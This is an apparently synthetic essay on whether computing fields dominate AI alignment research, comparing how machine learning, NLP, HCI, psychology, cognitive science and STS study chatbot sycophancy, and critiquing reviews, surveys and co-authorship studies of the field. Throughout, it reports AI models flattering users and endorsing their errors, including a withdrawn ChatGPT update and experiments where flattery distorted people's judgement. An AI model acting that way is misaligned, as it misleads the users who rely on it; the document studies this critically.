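# The dominance of computing fields in AI alignment research, and what cognitive science, psychology and science and technology studies can add

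## Alignment research and the disciplines that study people and technology

AI alignment is the task of making AI systems reliably do what people want, and the term also covers research on that task. This definition is close to Irving and Askell's (2019) in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, an early call for social scientists to join the work. *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) traces concern about alignment to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about giving our purposes to machines whose operation we cannot effectively interfere with.

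The phrase "what people want" does not specify which people. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) uses the principal-agent model from economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. Under this model, misalignment occurs when the AI system's objective is wrong or when the system and the people it works for have different information. In both cases, studying only the system leaves out the people it works for.

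Cognitive scientists have studied human values and judgement for decades. Yet in their workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write that their field has so far had a limited role in shaping how companies develop and deploy the most advanced AI systems. Whether that matters depends on which parts of alignment work involve people.

### From one rater's choice to a trained model

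Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is true or good. For *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. But they differed a good deal over which behaviours qualify. On average, they rated unwarranted praise as clearly sycophantic and a deferential tone as close to neutral. Most (88.7%) attributed sycophancy to training on human preferences.

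The usual form of that training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text, and they usually train it further on examples of good answers. They then use raters, people whose judgements of AI outputs help train or test a model. Suppose a user pastes in a short story and asks whether it is ready for a publisher, and a rater is shown two answers from the model. One calls the story gripping and suggests a new title. The other says, correctly, that the middle third drags. The rater has forty more pairs to judge, and she picks the kinder answer.

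Her choice is added to the preference data, which records which answers raters preferred. Developers use this data to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. In the widely used Bradley-Terry version, the gap between two scores sets the chance that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring answer. Equal scores mean even odds, a gap of one point means about 73%, and a gap of two means about 88%. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. No rater needs to read these new answers, and her choice affects them only by slightly raising the scores of kind answers to weak stories.

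One choice hardly matters. A leaning that thousands of raters share does, because the preference data record which answer won and not why.

Human judgement enters alignment training at other points besides comparing answers. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find it at every stage, from curating data to auditing systems and overseeing them in use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several of these stages at the company. OpenAI wrote it after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering.

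| Stage | Who judges | How flattery can get in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Curating data, writing model answers | Developers, paid writers | The examples are themselves too warm |
| Comparing answers | Raters | They pick the answer that agrees with the user |
| Weighting the reward signals | Engineers | "Do users like it?" counts for too much against "Is it correct?" |
| Review before launch | Expert testers, a small group of users | Users enjoy the flattery and testers' doubts carry little weight |
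| Auditing | Evaluators in or outside the company | They check for false claims and overlook praise |
| Use | Users, overseers | Thumbs-up clicks go back into training |

The arrangement depends on the judge being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. She can do this for a short story if she takes the time, but probably not for a long mathematical proof or a program of many thousand lines. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge well unaided. In one proposed method, debate, two AI systems argue for rival answers in front of a human judge.

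In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris and colleagues list five bottlenecks in human supervision. Bias and context sway people's judgement, and people hold different values and contest them. They also have limited attention, reason poorly about what would have happened otherwise, and cannot verify work beyond their expertise. Only the last bottleneck depends on AI being very capable. Limited attention, for example, already affects the tired rater with her forty comparisons.

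### How six disciplines would study the flattering chatbot

Machine learning (ML) is the study of algorithms that find patterns in data and apply them to new cases. Its researchers prove theorems, train models and compare scores on standard tests. They value a result that holds across many models, or a method that outperforms the previous one. They would ask what in the flattering chatbot's training causes the flattery and how to change it.

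In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) represented the user only as text in a prompt that contains a false belief, and divided the possible answers into those that endorse the belief and those that do not. They proved that light training pressure increases endorsement on a prompt when the endorsing answers earn a higher reward on average. For a given gap in average reward, the increase is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of the starting model's answers that endorse the belief, so it is small for a model that nearly always corrects the user. Under heavy pressure, average rewards no longer reliably predict the change, because a few endorsing answers with extreme rewards can determine the outcome. As a remedy, they proposed a penalty on agreement, the smallest correction that keeps sycophancy from rising above its starting level.

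Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that deals with human language. Its characteristic product is the benchmark, a fixed set of texts with a rule for scoring what models do with them, and researchers trust a benchmark more when its scores agree with human labels. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every one of these posts the community had voted that they were. Across 11 AI models, the answers told the poster otherwise in 51% of cases on average. (A language model did the labelling, which is now common practice.)

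This method's main weakness is the choice of what to score. SycEval, a benchmark that checks whether models give in when a user disputes a fact, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested. ELEPHANT, which scores validation and framing in personal advice, ranks Gemini as the least sycophantic. Ye and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the benchmarks measuring different behaviours, which seems right.

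Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) study people using systems, through interviews, prototypes, usage logs and trials. To them, a good result holds up in realistic use and helps a designer decide what to change. They would object that few people use a chatbot through a single test prompt. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (large language models, the systems behind chatbots), Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used two weeks of interaction context from 38 users, where earlier work had often given models prompts with no history. A psychologist would consider 38 people a small sample, but two weeks of context is much more than most natural language processing benchmarks include.

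ML, NLP and HCI have their homes mostly in computer science departments and at computing conferences, and together they make up the computing fields.

Psychologists would look first at the user. They typically run experiments with random assignment, preferably with hypotheses recorded in advance, and they trust an effect that chance is unlikely to explain and that recurs in a new sample. Cheng and colleagues, whose team included a psychologist, also ran an experiment of this kind. They had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives, over eight rounds, with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Afterwards, the people with the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher in quality and trusted it more, much as the rater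 with the short story did. The experiment measured the intentions people reported straight after one conversation, not whether they later apologised. The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* reports three such experiments with 2,405 people in all.

Psychologists also have long experience of measuring things that nobody can observe directly. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identified five common ways of measuring sycophancy, including asking the model "Are you sure?" and having a second model grade the first. None of the studies they reviewed explicitly measured how people perceive the behaviour. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) measures this perception with a questionnaire whose items draw on journal articles, blog posts and dictionary definitions. Psychologists consider such a scale a good result once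 statistical checks show that its items measure what they are meant to measure.

Cognitive science is the joint study of mind by psychology, linguistics, philosophy, computer science, neuroscience and anthropology. Its researchers want a model of the mental process that predicts what people do, and they often start by working out what a perfect reasoner would do. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, imagined such a reasoner talking to a flattering chatbot. Suppose she sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and guesses that the hidden rule is "goes up by two". The chatbot offers 8, 10, 12, which fits her guess, so her confidence rises. But the chatbot chose the example to fit her guess, so it gives her no new information about the rule. In their model, each reasoner grows surer of whatever she guessed first, even though beliefs averaged over many reasoners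 do not change.

Batista and Griffiths then gave the task to 557 people, with "all three numbers are even" as the true rule. Among people who saw random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who worked with an unmodified GPT-5.1. Batista and Griffiths had also predicted that examples confirming a person's guess would lead to fewer discoveries than examples contradicting it. The rates differed in that direction (8.4% against 14.1%), but chance could account for the gap. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a formal model alone, and adds that telling users about sycophancy may lower the risk but will probably not remove it.

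Science and technology studies (STS) examines how people make and use science and technology, mostly through fieldwork, interviews, history and conceptual analysis. Its researchers treat a technology and the people, organisations and rules around it as one "sociotechnical" system. They would probably care more about how the chatbot came to be on sale than about how much it flatters. There seems to be no STS field study of chatbot flattery yet, but one would start from a document like OpenAI's account. OpenAI had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its tests on fixed datasets generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update in late April 2025 and began withdrawing it within days.

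A fieldworker would want to know who could have stopped the launch, why OpenAI's own research on emotional reliance had not become part of its launch checks, and how staff describe what happened when they are not writing for the public. A good STS study explains why people in a particular place acted as they did, and supports that explanation with several kinds of source. It may also show that something everyone took as given, such as "user preference", was a decision somebody made.

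### Four meanings of disciplinary bias

Someone who says that alignment research has a disciplinary bias can mean at least four things.

The most obvious kind of dominance is a skew in who does the research, which an investigator can check by looking up authors' training and employers. Classifying authors by field still takes some judgement. For example, Thomas Griffiths belongs to both the computer science and psychology departments at Princeton, and human-computer interaction (HCI) counts as computing although much of it studies people.

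A skew can also lie in which problems researchers choose. Of the 70 sycophancy papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 covered models that openly side with a user's error on a checkable matter, 12 covered open praise of the user's abilities or character, and one covered quieter deference to the user's supposed competence. (A paper could fall into several groups, and the review did not aim to be exhaustive.)

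Another question is which methods count as evidence. OpenAI gave more weight to numbers from user trials than to testers' sense that something was wrong.

Finally, researchers may cite some fields and not others. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) cites studies of flattery from marketing and political speech. In their survey of earlier work on sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues discuss papers on language models.

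Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others, as the flattery cases show. The count of 44 papers against 12 does not show who wrote them. Checkable errors are easier to measure, and a psychologist short of time might choose to study them too. The testers whom OpenAI overruled were experienced model designers on its own staff, so ranking some methods above others can do harm without excluding any discipline. Citation counts can also mislead. Shapira and colleagues cite the psychologists Thurstone (1927) and Luce (1959), but for the mathematics of choice that underlies the reward model, and a citation count would record this as contact with psychology. Nor do researchers' disciplines determine their methods, since computer scientists can run a careful experiment on people, and a team that includes a psychologist can publish only benchmark scores.

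A skew toward computing fields is not a fault by itself, just as it is not a fault that geologists write most of the papers on volcanoes. Researchers disagree about which field should be responsible for alignment. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* calls the supervision of superhuman systems an ML problem, while *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (2021) classifies many of the open questions as systems engineering. If either is right about a given problem, we should want many engineers working on it.

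Alignment research's skew toward computing is a fault if it leaves out something that matters to alignment and that another field could have supplied. The narrow choice of problems probably meets that test. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it had reduced sycophancy in GPT-5, but Ye and colleagues found that GPT-5 remained substantially sycophantic on the ELEPHANT benchmark when people asked for personal advice. The withdrawn ChatGPT update is weaker evidence than it appears, because OpenAI did not need to hire social scientists to respond as it did, by adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promising to give its testers' impressions more weight.

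## What counts and reviews of published papers show

Nobody seems to have published a count of each author's discipline across a large set of alignment papers, which would be the most direct test of whether computing fields dominate the research. The closest available evidence is a count of disciplines across AI research in general, four reviews that sort papers on alignment or AI safety by topic and method, and a study of co-authorship.

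### Disciplines in 101,919 AI papers

Policy papers often recommend mixed teams to bring social concerns into technical AI research. In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) checked whether mixed teams do this. They collected papers from 2014 to 2024 in four sections of arXiv (artificial intelligence, computer vision, computational linguistics, and computers and society). ArXiv is a public server where researchers post papers, often before peer review. After removing duplicates, they had 101,919 papers.

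The researchers looked up each author's earlier publications in Semantic Scholar, a database that assigns each paper a field of study. They sorted the fields into three groups: computer science and engineering, natural sciences and medicine, and social sciences and humanities. An author with at least 90% of earlier papers in one group got that label alone, and anyone else got two labels. For example, an author with 19 computing papers and one in sociology is labelled only a computer scientist, but an author with 17 and three is labelled both a computer scientist and a social scientist, which is enough to make a team interdisciplinary.

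The rule classifies people by what they have published, which may differ from their training. A psychologist who moved into ML ten years ago and has published at computing conferences since will probably be classified as a computer scientist. Markus and colleagues mention a similar problem with computational social scientists.

They also measured how much each paper dealt with social matters. Two research assistants labelled 1,002 sentences as "societal" or not, and a co-author settled disagreements. A sentence was societal if it mentioned an ethical value such as fairness, privacy or safety, or a public issue such as misinformation or public health. Even a mention of political tweets as data was enough. They then trained a classifier on these labels, a statistical model that estimates how likely a new sentence is to be societal, and ran it on abstracts, introductions and conclusions.

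The classifier agreed with the human labels on 94% of test sentences. But about half of the labelled sentences were chosen because they contained words like "fairness", so the classifier may do worse on ordinary sentences from, say, a computer vision paper. The text-extraction software also failed to extract the abstract from 86% of the papers and the conclusion from 35%, so many scores are based mostly on the introduction.

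| Team | Average share of societal sentences | Difference from computing-only teams, after adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing only | 7.8% | – |
| With natural or medical scientists | 13.2% | +3.3 points |
| With social scientists or humanists | 20.9% | +5.6 points |
| With both | 12.5% | +5.0 points |

The adjusted figures control for year, arXiv section, team size and paper length. For teams with social scientists or humanists, the adjustment reduces the gap from 13.1 points to 5.6, presumably because these teams post more often to the section on computers and society, where papers generally contain more societal sentences. The remaining gap is still sizeable, but it doesn't show that adding a social scientist changes a paper, because a team may invite one after it has chosen a social topic.

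Between 2014 and 2024, the share of societal sentences from teams with social scientists or humanists fell from 25.7% to 3.8%, while the share from computing-only teams rose from 49.0% to 71.2%.

Some other numbers in the version dated September 3, 2025 are inconsistent. Markus and colleagues write that interdisciplinary teams have stayed at about 75% of the total, but in their caption to the chart of team types, computing-only teams are the majority in every year. The caption must be right, and the 75% almost certainly refers to computing-only teams. If computing-only teams wrote just 25 of every 100 papers, and the other teams averaged 12.5%, the lowest figure for any mixed type, computing-only teams would supply about 17% of the societal sentences, far below the 49% to 71% reported.

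Markus and colleagues' statement that 26% of all sentences are societal is harder to explain, because groups that average between 7.8% and 20.9% cannot average 26% together. A count over sentences could come out higher than an average over papers if long papers were much more societal than short ones, but they found long papers slightly less societal. Their robustness check is also puzzling. They report that lowering the 90% threshold to 80% and 75% produced more interdisciplinary teams, but under the rule as they describe it, fewer authors would get two labels and the number of such teams should fall. Computing-only teams ranked below mixed ones in every check, so I put more weight on that ranking than on the overall level.

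### How team numbers change the totals

An example with invented team numbers shows that a fall from 25.7% to 3.8% does not have to mean that social scientists lost interest in social questions or that computer scientists overtook them.

In a hypothetical set of 100 papers with 100 sentences each, 10 papers by mixed teams would contain 209 societal sentences, at a rate of 20.9%. The other 90, by computing-only teams, would contain 702, at 7.8%. Mixed teams would therefore have written 22.9% of the 911 societal sentences.

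Now suppose mixed teams write two papers and computing-only teams write 98, with the same interests as before. The mixed teams supply about 42 societal sentences and the computing-only teams about 764, so the mixed teams' share is 5.2%. That share has fallen by more than three quarters only because mixed teams write fewer of the papers.

Markus and colleagues report a similar change in the real data, where teams with social scientists or humanists became a smaller share of the total. This may not explain the whole trend. They think computer scientists themselves have become more concerned with social questions, perhaps because conferences began to ask for impact statements or because the field has moved towards applications.

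A rough test is to assume that each type of team kept its average for the whole period and that papers were equally long. The reported shares would then imply that computing-only teams grew from about 66% of papers in 2014 to about 81% in 2024, while teams with social scientists or humanists shrank from about 13% to under 2%. But Markus and colleagues found no trend in the computing-only share of papers. So the shrinking number of teams with social scientists probably accounts for much of the decline in those teams' reported share, while computing-only teams have probably also become more societal relative to the rest. Yearly averages for each type of team would show whether this is right.

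These findings are not specific to alignment, since medical imaging was among the most frequent societal topics in the corpus. Markus and colleagues chose arXiv because it captures the technical community, and they left out work published in the journals of other fields. A sociologist who stopped posting to arXiv and went back to sociology journals would no longer appear in their data.

### Three reviews of alignment papers

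*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviews 411 papers, selected from 34,213 published between January 2019 and January 2024. The papers came from leading venues in HCI, NLP, ML and related areas. The review calls alignment "bidirectional" because people also adapt to AI, and it argues that alignment research should study this too.

They compared the papers with a list of 69 human values, built by extending the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. For more than twenty of these, including loyalty, humility and protecting the environment, they found no papers in their collection. They also found much less work on evaluation with human participants than on automatic evaluation, where a program or a fixed test does the scoring.

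The list makes the gaps easy to see but does not show that they matter equally. An AI system that ignores loyalty may cause trouble when it advises someone on a family quarrel. It is less clear what alignment researchers lose by neglecting "an exciting life", another value without a paper.

In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) looked only at NLP. They searched the online archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional society, for papers on whether an AI system's behaviour is socially desirable. They started with 37,260 abstracts from 2022 to 2025. A keyword search narrowed these to 1,089 papers, and removing clusters on unrelated topics such as medical text left 790. Three annotators then read the titles and abstracts and kept 281.

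When Dönmez and Falenska grouped these papers by the words in their abstracts, 75 were about learning from preference data, 45 about bias and stereotypes, and 32 about safety against harmful use. Another 66 dealt with values, morality or culture. The annotators also labelled each paper's target behaviour, most often as "underspecified".

Dönmez and Falenska conclude that researchers rarely justify their design choices with theory. They accepted a fairly broad range of justifications, including a named framework, a concept from social science, or a reasoned argument about why a behaviour suits a given population. They read all the papers on values, morality and culture closely, but only selected papers from the other groups, and they chose some of those because the terms were ambiguous. Their conclusion is therefore less certain for the 215 papers in the other groups. Even among the papers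 on values, morality and culture, they cite about two dozen that rely on established theory, such as surveys from social science or frameworks from moral psychology.

Their keywords may have hidden some of the work they were looking for. They treat social norms as one of three basic concepts, next to values and moral judgements, but they dropped "norm" from the search because it matched too many irrelevant papers. (In mathematics a norm measures the size of a vector, so the word is common in ML.)

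McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, searched Scopus, a database that covers many academic fields, but kept only papers it tags as computer science. They did this because the phrase "value alignment" also returned irrelevant papers from engineering and mathematics. Papers with a second tag, such as psychology, could stay. The search returned 734 papers, of which 128 remained after screening. The team added 44 from reference lists, for a total of 172, and one person coded 85 of these in full. In choosing the 85, the team preferred papers on building systems and set aside those mainly about governance.

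Most of the reviewed work concerned technical problems, especially how a system can learn a reward. Work on which values to choose was rarer and stayed abstract. Discussions of ethics centred on three Western theories: consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics.

McKinlay and colleagues say the main barrier to interdisciplinary work is translating ideas between fields. In one of their examples, researchers tried to imitate human decision-making in software but had no formal description of the brain's functions accurate enough to copy. In another, the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan describes a cultural divide in which humanities scholars can recognise a moral hazard but struggle to state it in a form that engineers can build on, while engineers cannot always describe their own work in terms those scholars understand.

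Translation is a plausible barrier, as the tired rater from the story example suggests. A psychologist can say that fatigue distorts the rater's choices, but an engineer needs to know by how much, and on which pairs, to correct the reward model. Still, there is little support for the claim that translation is the *main* barrier. The claim comes from remarks in published papers, and McKinlay and colleagues did not compare translation with other possible barriers such as funding, hiring or peer review. Projects that failed for those reasons may never have produced a paper to include.

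### How the choice of venue creates a skew

All three reviews drew on venues where computer scientists publish. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that there are 1,000 alignment papers. Computing venues published 600 of them, and computing-only teams wrote 90% of those. Journals of psychology, philosophy, law and STS published the other 400, and computing-only teams wrote 20% of those. Computing-only teams therefore wrote 540 plus 80 of the 1,000 papers, or 62%. A reviewer who searches only the computing venues will find 90%, and reading ten times as many papers from the same venues will not bring her estimate closer to 62%.

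The same thing can happen to a list of research gaps. McKinlay and colleagues found no research explicitly aimed at improving how people express values, goals and preferences, and suggest this as an opportunity. Psychologists and economists have studied how to draw out people's preferences for decades, mostly outside computer science. The gap may well be real within computing, but a computer scientist who takes it as a gap in human knowledge could spend years reinventing methods that other departments already teach.

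Reviews of computing papers can be sound evidence about computing. The NLP archive is the right place to study how NLP researchers handle values, and Dönmez and Falenska say that their results reflect that community and that neighbouring ones may have other priorities. It is a mistake, though, to cite such reviews as evidence that alignment research consists of computing papers, because they covered only computing papers.

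In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) came closer to a fair sample. They searched Scopus and Web of Science, which they chose because these databases cover more than computer science. Their subject was AI safety, which is broader than alignment and includes problems such as image classifiers failing on blurred pictures. Their search, finished on November 1, 2023, returned 2,666 papers. They found 117 more by following references from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 after screening.

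In Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review, the largest group of papers developed algorithms and tested them on data, and the most common risk was noise and outliers in the data. But when they mapped the words in titles and abstracts, the largest cluster was about people, health and society, with themes such as trust and accountability. Many safety researchers seem to give human concerns as their reason for working on a problem and then, most commonly, build an algorithm.

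This is the best evidence among the reviews that the skew towards computing doesn't come only from where people searched. It isn't conclusive, because other choices also favoured computing. One search term was "robust", which brings in a lot of statistical work on noisy data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also excluded papers whose stated motivation did not include a need for safe AI *algorithms*, and papers whose contribution applied to only one narrow area of use. An STS paper based on a year of observing nurses work with a diagnostic system could be excluded on both grounds.

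They also left out most preprints and online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where some communities do much of their AI safety discussion. It is hard to guess which way this skews the result, because much of the forums' content is conceptual argument, which is neither typical ML nor typical social science.

A better sample would start from the topic and include work from any source. A reviewer could find some of it in general databases, but would have to add preprints, forum posts, company reports and books, since STS scholars publish much of their best work in books. The search would also need terms from each field's vocabulary. Few psychologists call their work "alignment", but they have written a lot about trust in automation and how people weigh advice. These terms would bring in many irrelevant papers, as happened to McKinlay and colleagues, and people from several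 fields would have to read the results to remove them. Filtering by subject tag is quicker but excludes papers the reviewer is looking for.

To find out who does the research, she would also need the authors' training and departments, which are better evidence of discipline than where they have published. She should report results for computing venues separately from all others, because if the skew were large in both groups, the mix of venues in the sample could not explain it.

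The result of a wide search depends on what the reviewer counts as alignment research. Psychologists will look well represented if every study of trust in automation counts, but almost absent if a paper must use the word "alignment". Publishing both figures is probably the only honest option.

### Co-authorship between AI safety and AI ethics

Researchers from different fields may also publish at the same conferences without ever working together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examines such a division between AI safety and AI ethics. It describes safety researchers as concerned mainly with keeping control of very capable systems, and ethics researchers as concerned with fairness, accountability and harms that already occur. The ethics side draws partly on STS.

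Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 by keyword. They found 2,874 with only safety keywords, 2,959 with only ethics keywords and 609 with both. They also mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and report that 83.1% of the ties are within safety or within ethics. If authors on two sides of about equal size paired up at random, the figure would be close to 50%.

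The method creates some of this apparent deep split. Roytburg and Miller label authors by their papers, and a shared paper counts towards the labels of all its co-authors, so an author with only safety papers can never have a tie to an author with only ethics papers. Every tie across the divide must involve someone who has worked on both, and such people make up 51% of the authors in the network. The 83.1% therefore depends heavily on which side Roytburg and Miller put them. They tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors at random, but shuffling also breaks the link between sharing a paper and sharing a label, so it cannot correct for this.

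They also argue that contact between the sides depends on a few people. They found that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between safety researchers and ethics researchers. With shuffled labels, the figure was 52.9%. Most of the concentration is thus an ordinary feature of a network in which a few people have many co-authors, and it would appear between almost any two groups. The distance between the sides is slightly more informative. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs from opposite sides are connected, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels, though the problem with shared papers affects this comparison too.

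Roytburg and Miller did not record the researchers' disciplines. All 12 conferences are in computing, although those on fairness and ethics also attract lawyers, philosophers and social scientists. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher who never meet could therefore both have doctorates in computer science.

### Evidence for each meaning of disciplinary bias

The six studies support the four meanings of disciplinary bias unevenly.

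| Study | Who does the research | Which problems | Which methods count | Whose work they cite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Markus and colleagues | Yes, for AI at large | Yes, for AI at large | No | No |
| Shen and colleagues | No | Yes, within computing | Weakly | No |
| Dönmez and Falenska | No | Yes, within NLP | Weakly | Weakly |
| McKinlay and colleagues | No | Yes, within computing | No | Weakly |
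| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | No | Yes, for AI safety | Weakly | No |
| Roytburg and Miller | No | Only a split between two topics | No | No |

The evidence is strongest on which problems researchers choose. The evidence on who does the research covers AI as a whole, so applying it here means assuming that alignment resembles the rest of AI. That is a reasonable guess, but alignment has also attracted philosophers from the start, so its mix of disciplines could differ.

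The entries under methods are weak because a review can show which methods appear in print, but not which ones referees rejected or researchers never considered. If few alignment papers use interviews, referees may distrust interviews, or researchers may not have submitted papers that use them. Surveying researchers, as O'Donovan and colleagues did with AI researchers, is a better way to find out.

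Citations are the least studied of the four. McKinlay and colleagues report that about a quarter of their 172 papers cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, so computing papers cite at least one outsider. Roytburg and Miller considered using citations but decided against it, since a citation is a noisy sign of influence and may be little more than a courtesy. Still, a count of references by field would be easy to make, and researchers have done similar work on the publication record of the Cognitive Science Society. For alignment, the count would have to separately list borrowed equations, like the one behind the reward model.

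## Surveys and field studies of AI researchers

Surveys and field studies can show why a researcher decided against running a study, which a count of papers cannot. An engineer might suspect that tired raters distort a reward model, work out the cost of an experiment with 200 raters, and run a benchmark instead because a conference deadline is three weeks away. She could explain that choice in a survey, but people do not always know their reasons or disclose them. A fieldworker in her office might notice that her supervisor would have turned the experiment down anyway.

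### A survey of 4,260 AI researchers

In the summer of 2024, STS scholars at University College London emailed 99,516 randomly selected people who had written arXiv papers on AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) describes this as probably the largest survey of AI researchers so far. The paper reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. Only 5.3% finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the people invited.

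With so few replies, the respondents may be friendlier to social science than AI researchers are in general. People willing to fill in a questionnaire from an STS department probably have some interest in the social side of AI.

The team took names from the arXiv sections for artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and computational linguistics, so someone who posts only in the sections for human-computer interaction or for computers and society could not be invited. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, similarly complained that the organisers of an earlier survey had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

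The questionnaire included lists of possible harms and benefits taken from surveys of the British public, statements to agree or disagree with, and one open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers to the open question by hand.

The most relevant finding is in the team's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025). According to its summary, AI researchers want the technology to embody human values but ignore work in the social sciences. Markus and colleagues, who counted the disciplines behind AI papers, cite this more mildly, as "limited" attention. The milder wording is safer, since the 4,260 researchers surveyed are unlikely to all ignore social science. The survey covered only AI researchers, so its results can't show whether they ignore social science more than chemists do.

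The answers to the open question fit the finding. About 5.4% of them were about non-experts misunderstanding AI, and about 0.1%, or roughly four people, were about the public having no say in it. STS scholars say the first concern reflects a "deficit model" of the public, which attributes people's worries about a technology to a lack of knowledge.

O'Donovan and colleagues also stress that only 3% of researchers named existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similar catastrophe. They read this as a corrective to the field of AI safety. But the question asked for one worry, so the 3% leaves out any researcher who put extinction second. The team also coded "alignment and control" as a separate category, which another 4% named.

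The survey provides rare, though limited, evidence of how much the make-up of a field affects its concerns. Bias was the main worry of 8% of women and 4% of men, and 81% of respondents were men. If half had been women, and the rates for women and men had stayed the same, the share naming bias would have risen from just under 5% to 6%. Discipline may well affect the choice of research problems more than gender does, but a modest change in who does the research need not change its priorities much.

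### Surveys closer to alignment

Most of the UCL respondents probably do not work on alignment. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed a group closer to the field, 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17 of them. They recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which attracts both communities. The main research area was technical for 32 respondents, sociotechnical for 26, governance for 25 and normative (what AI systems ought to do) for 10.

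To compare groups, the team sought out people from areas that had too few respondents. The proportions therefore partly reflect the team's choices and do not establish that a third of the field is technical.

Bo and colleagues asked about "human research", meaning the collection of data directly from people through methods such as interviews, experiments and fieldwork. All four groups of researchers agreed that it produces valuable evidence. Technical researchers tended to value it less than the others did, and they collaborated less across disciplines. Respondents rated interviews and other qualitative methods highly, alone or combined with quantitative ones, but seldom used them.

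The interviewees were probably more favorable to human research than the field as a whole, because they chose to take part and ten of the 17 already had some experience of such work or similar work. The survey has a milder form of the same problem, since people who think human research is a waste of time have little reason to answer questions about it.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked 111 AI experts how well they knew ideas in alignment and ML. Forty-seven percent said they knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. Most did not know the terms "scalable oversight" or "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would seek similar means, such as money and computing power. The AI safety researchers knew the alignment ideas better than the other experts did but were slightly less familiar with ML. They made up 9% of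 the sample, about ten people, so this comparison is weak evidence.

No survey seems to have recorded what a representative sample of alignment researchers studied at university. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology study presented in August 2026, addresses the question indirectly by mapping who publishes together in AI safety and examining the field's job advertisements. It describes researchers with "hybrid credentials" who connect universities with companies. The job advertisements could be especially useful because an employer who asks for a computer science degree excludes psychologists before they can write any papers that a publication count would include.

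### The culture of AI safety

The best-known study of AI safety researchers as a community is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024). An epistemic culture, a concept from STS, is the set of habits by which a group of researchers produces knowledge and decides what to believe. Ahmed and colleagues examined how people in AI safety built and maintain such a culture through online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

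They trace much of the culture to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. In their account, recruiting people and producing knowledge support each other. Their example is an invented computer science student who wonders about the ethics of the technology she is learning to build. She joins a student group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online forums, and goes to work at a company that builds language models. In the evenings she reads safety papers on the same forums, where others like her also learn which problems matter.

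Funding sped this up. In 2022, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave a large amount of money to such causes through the FTX Future Fund. The fund closed after his exchange went bankrupt later that year, but Ahmed and colleagues found the community still thriving.

The study is good evidence that these routes into the field exist, but not of how many alignment researchers took them or what they had studied before. It also describes the field before a large wave of newcomers. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, reports that applications to the training programme MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) rose about twentyfold in three years.

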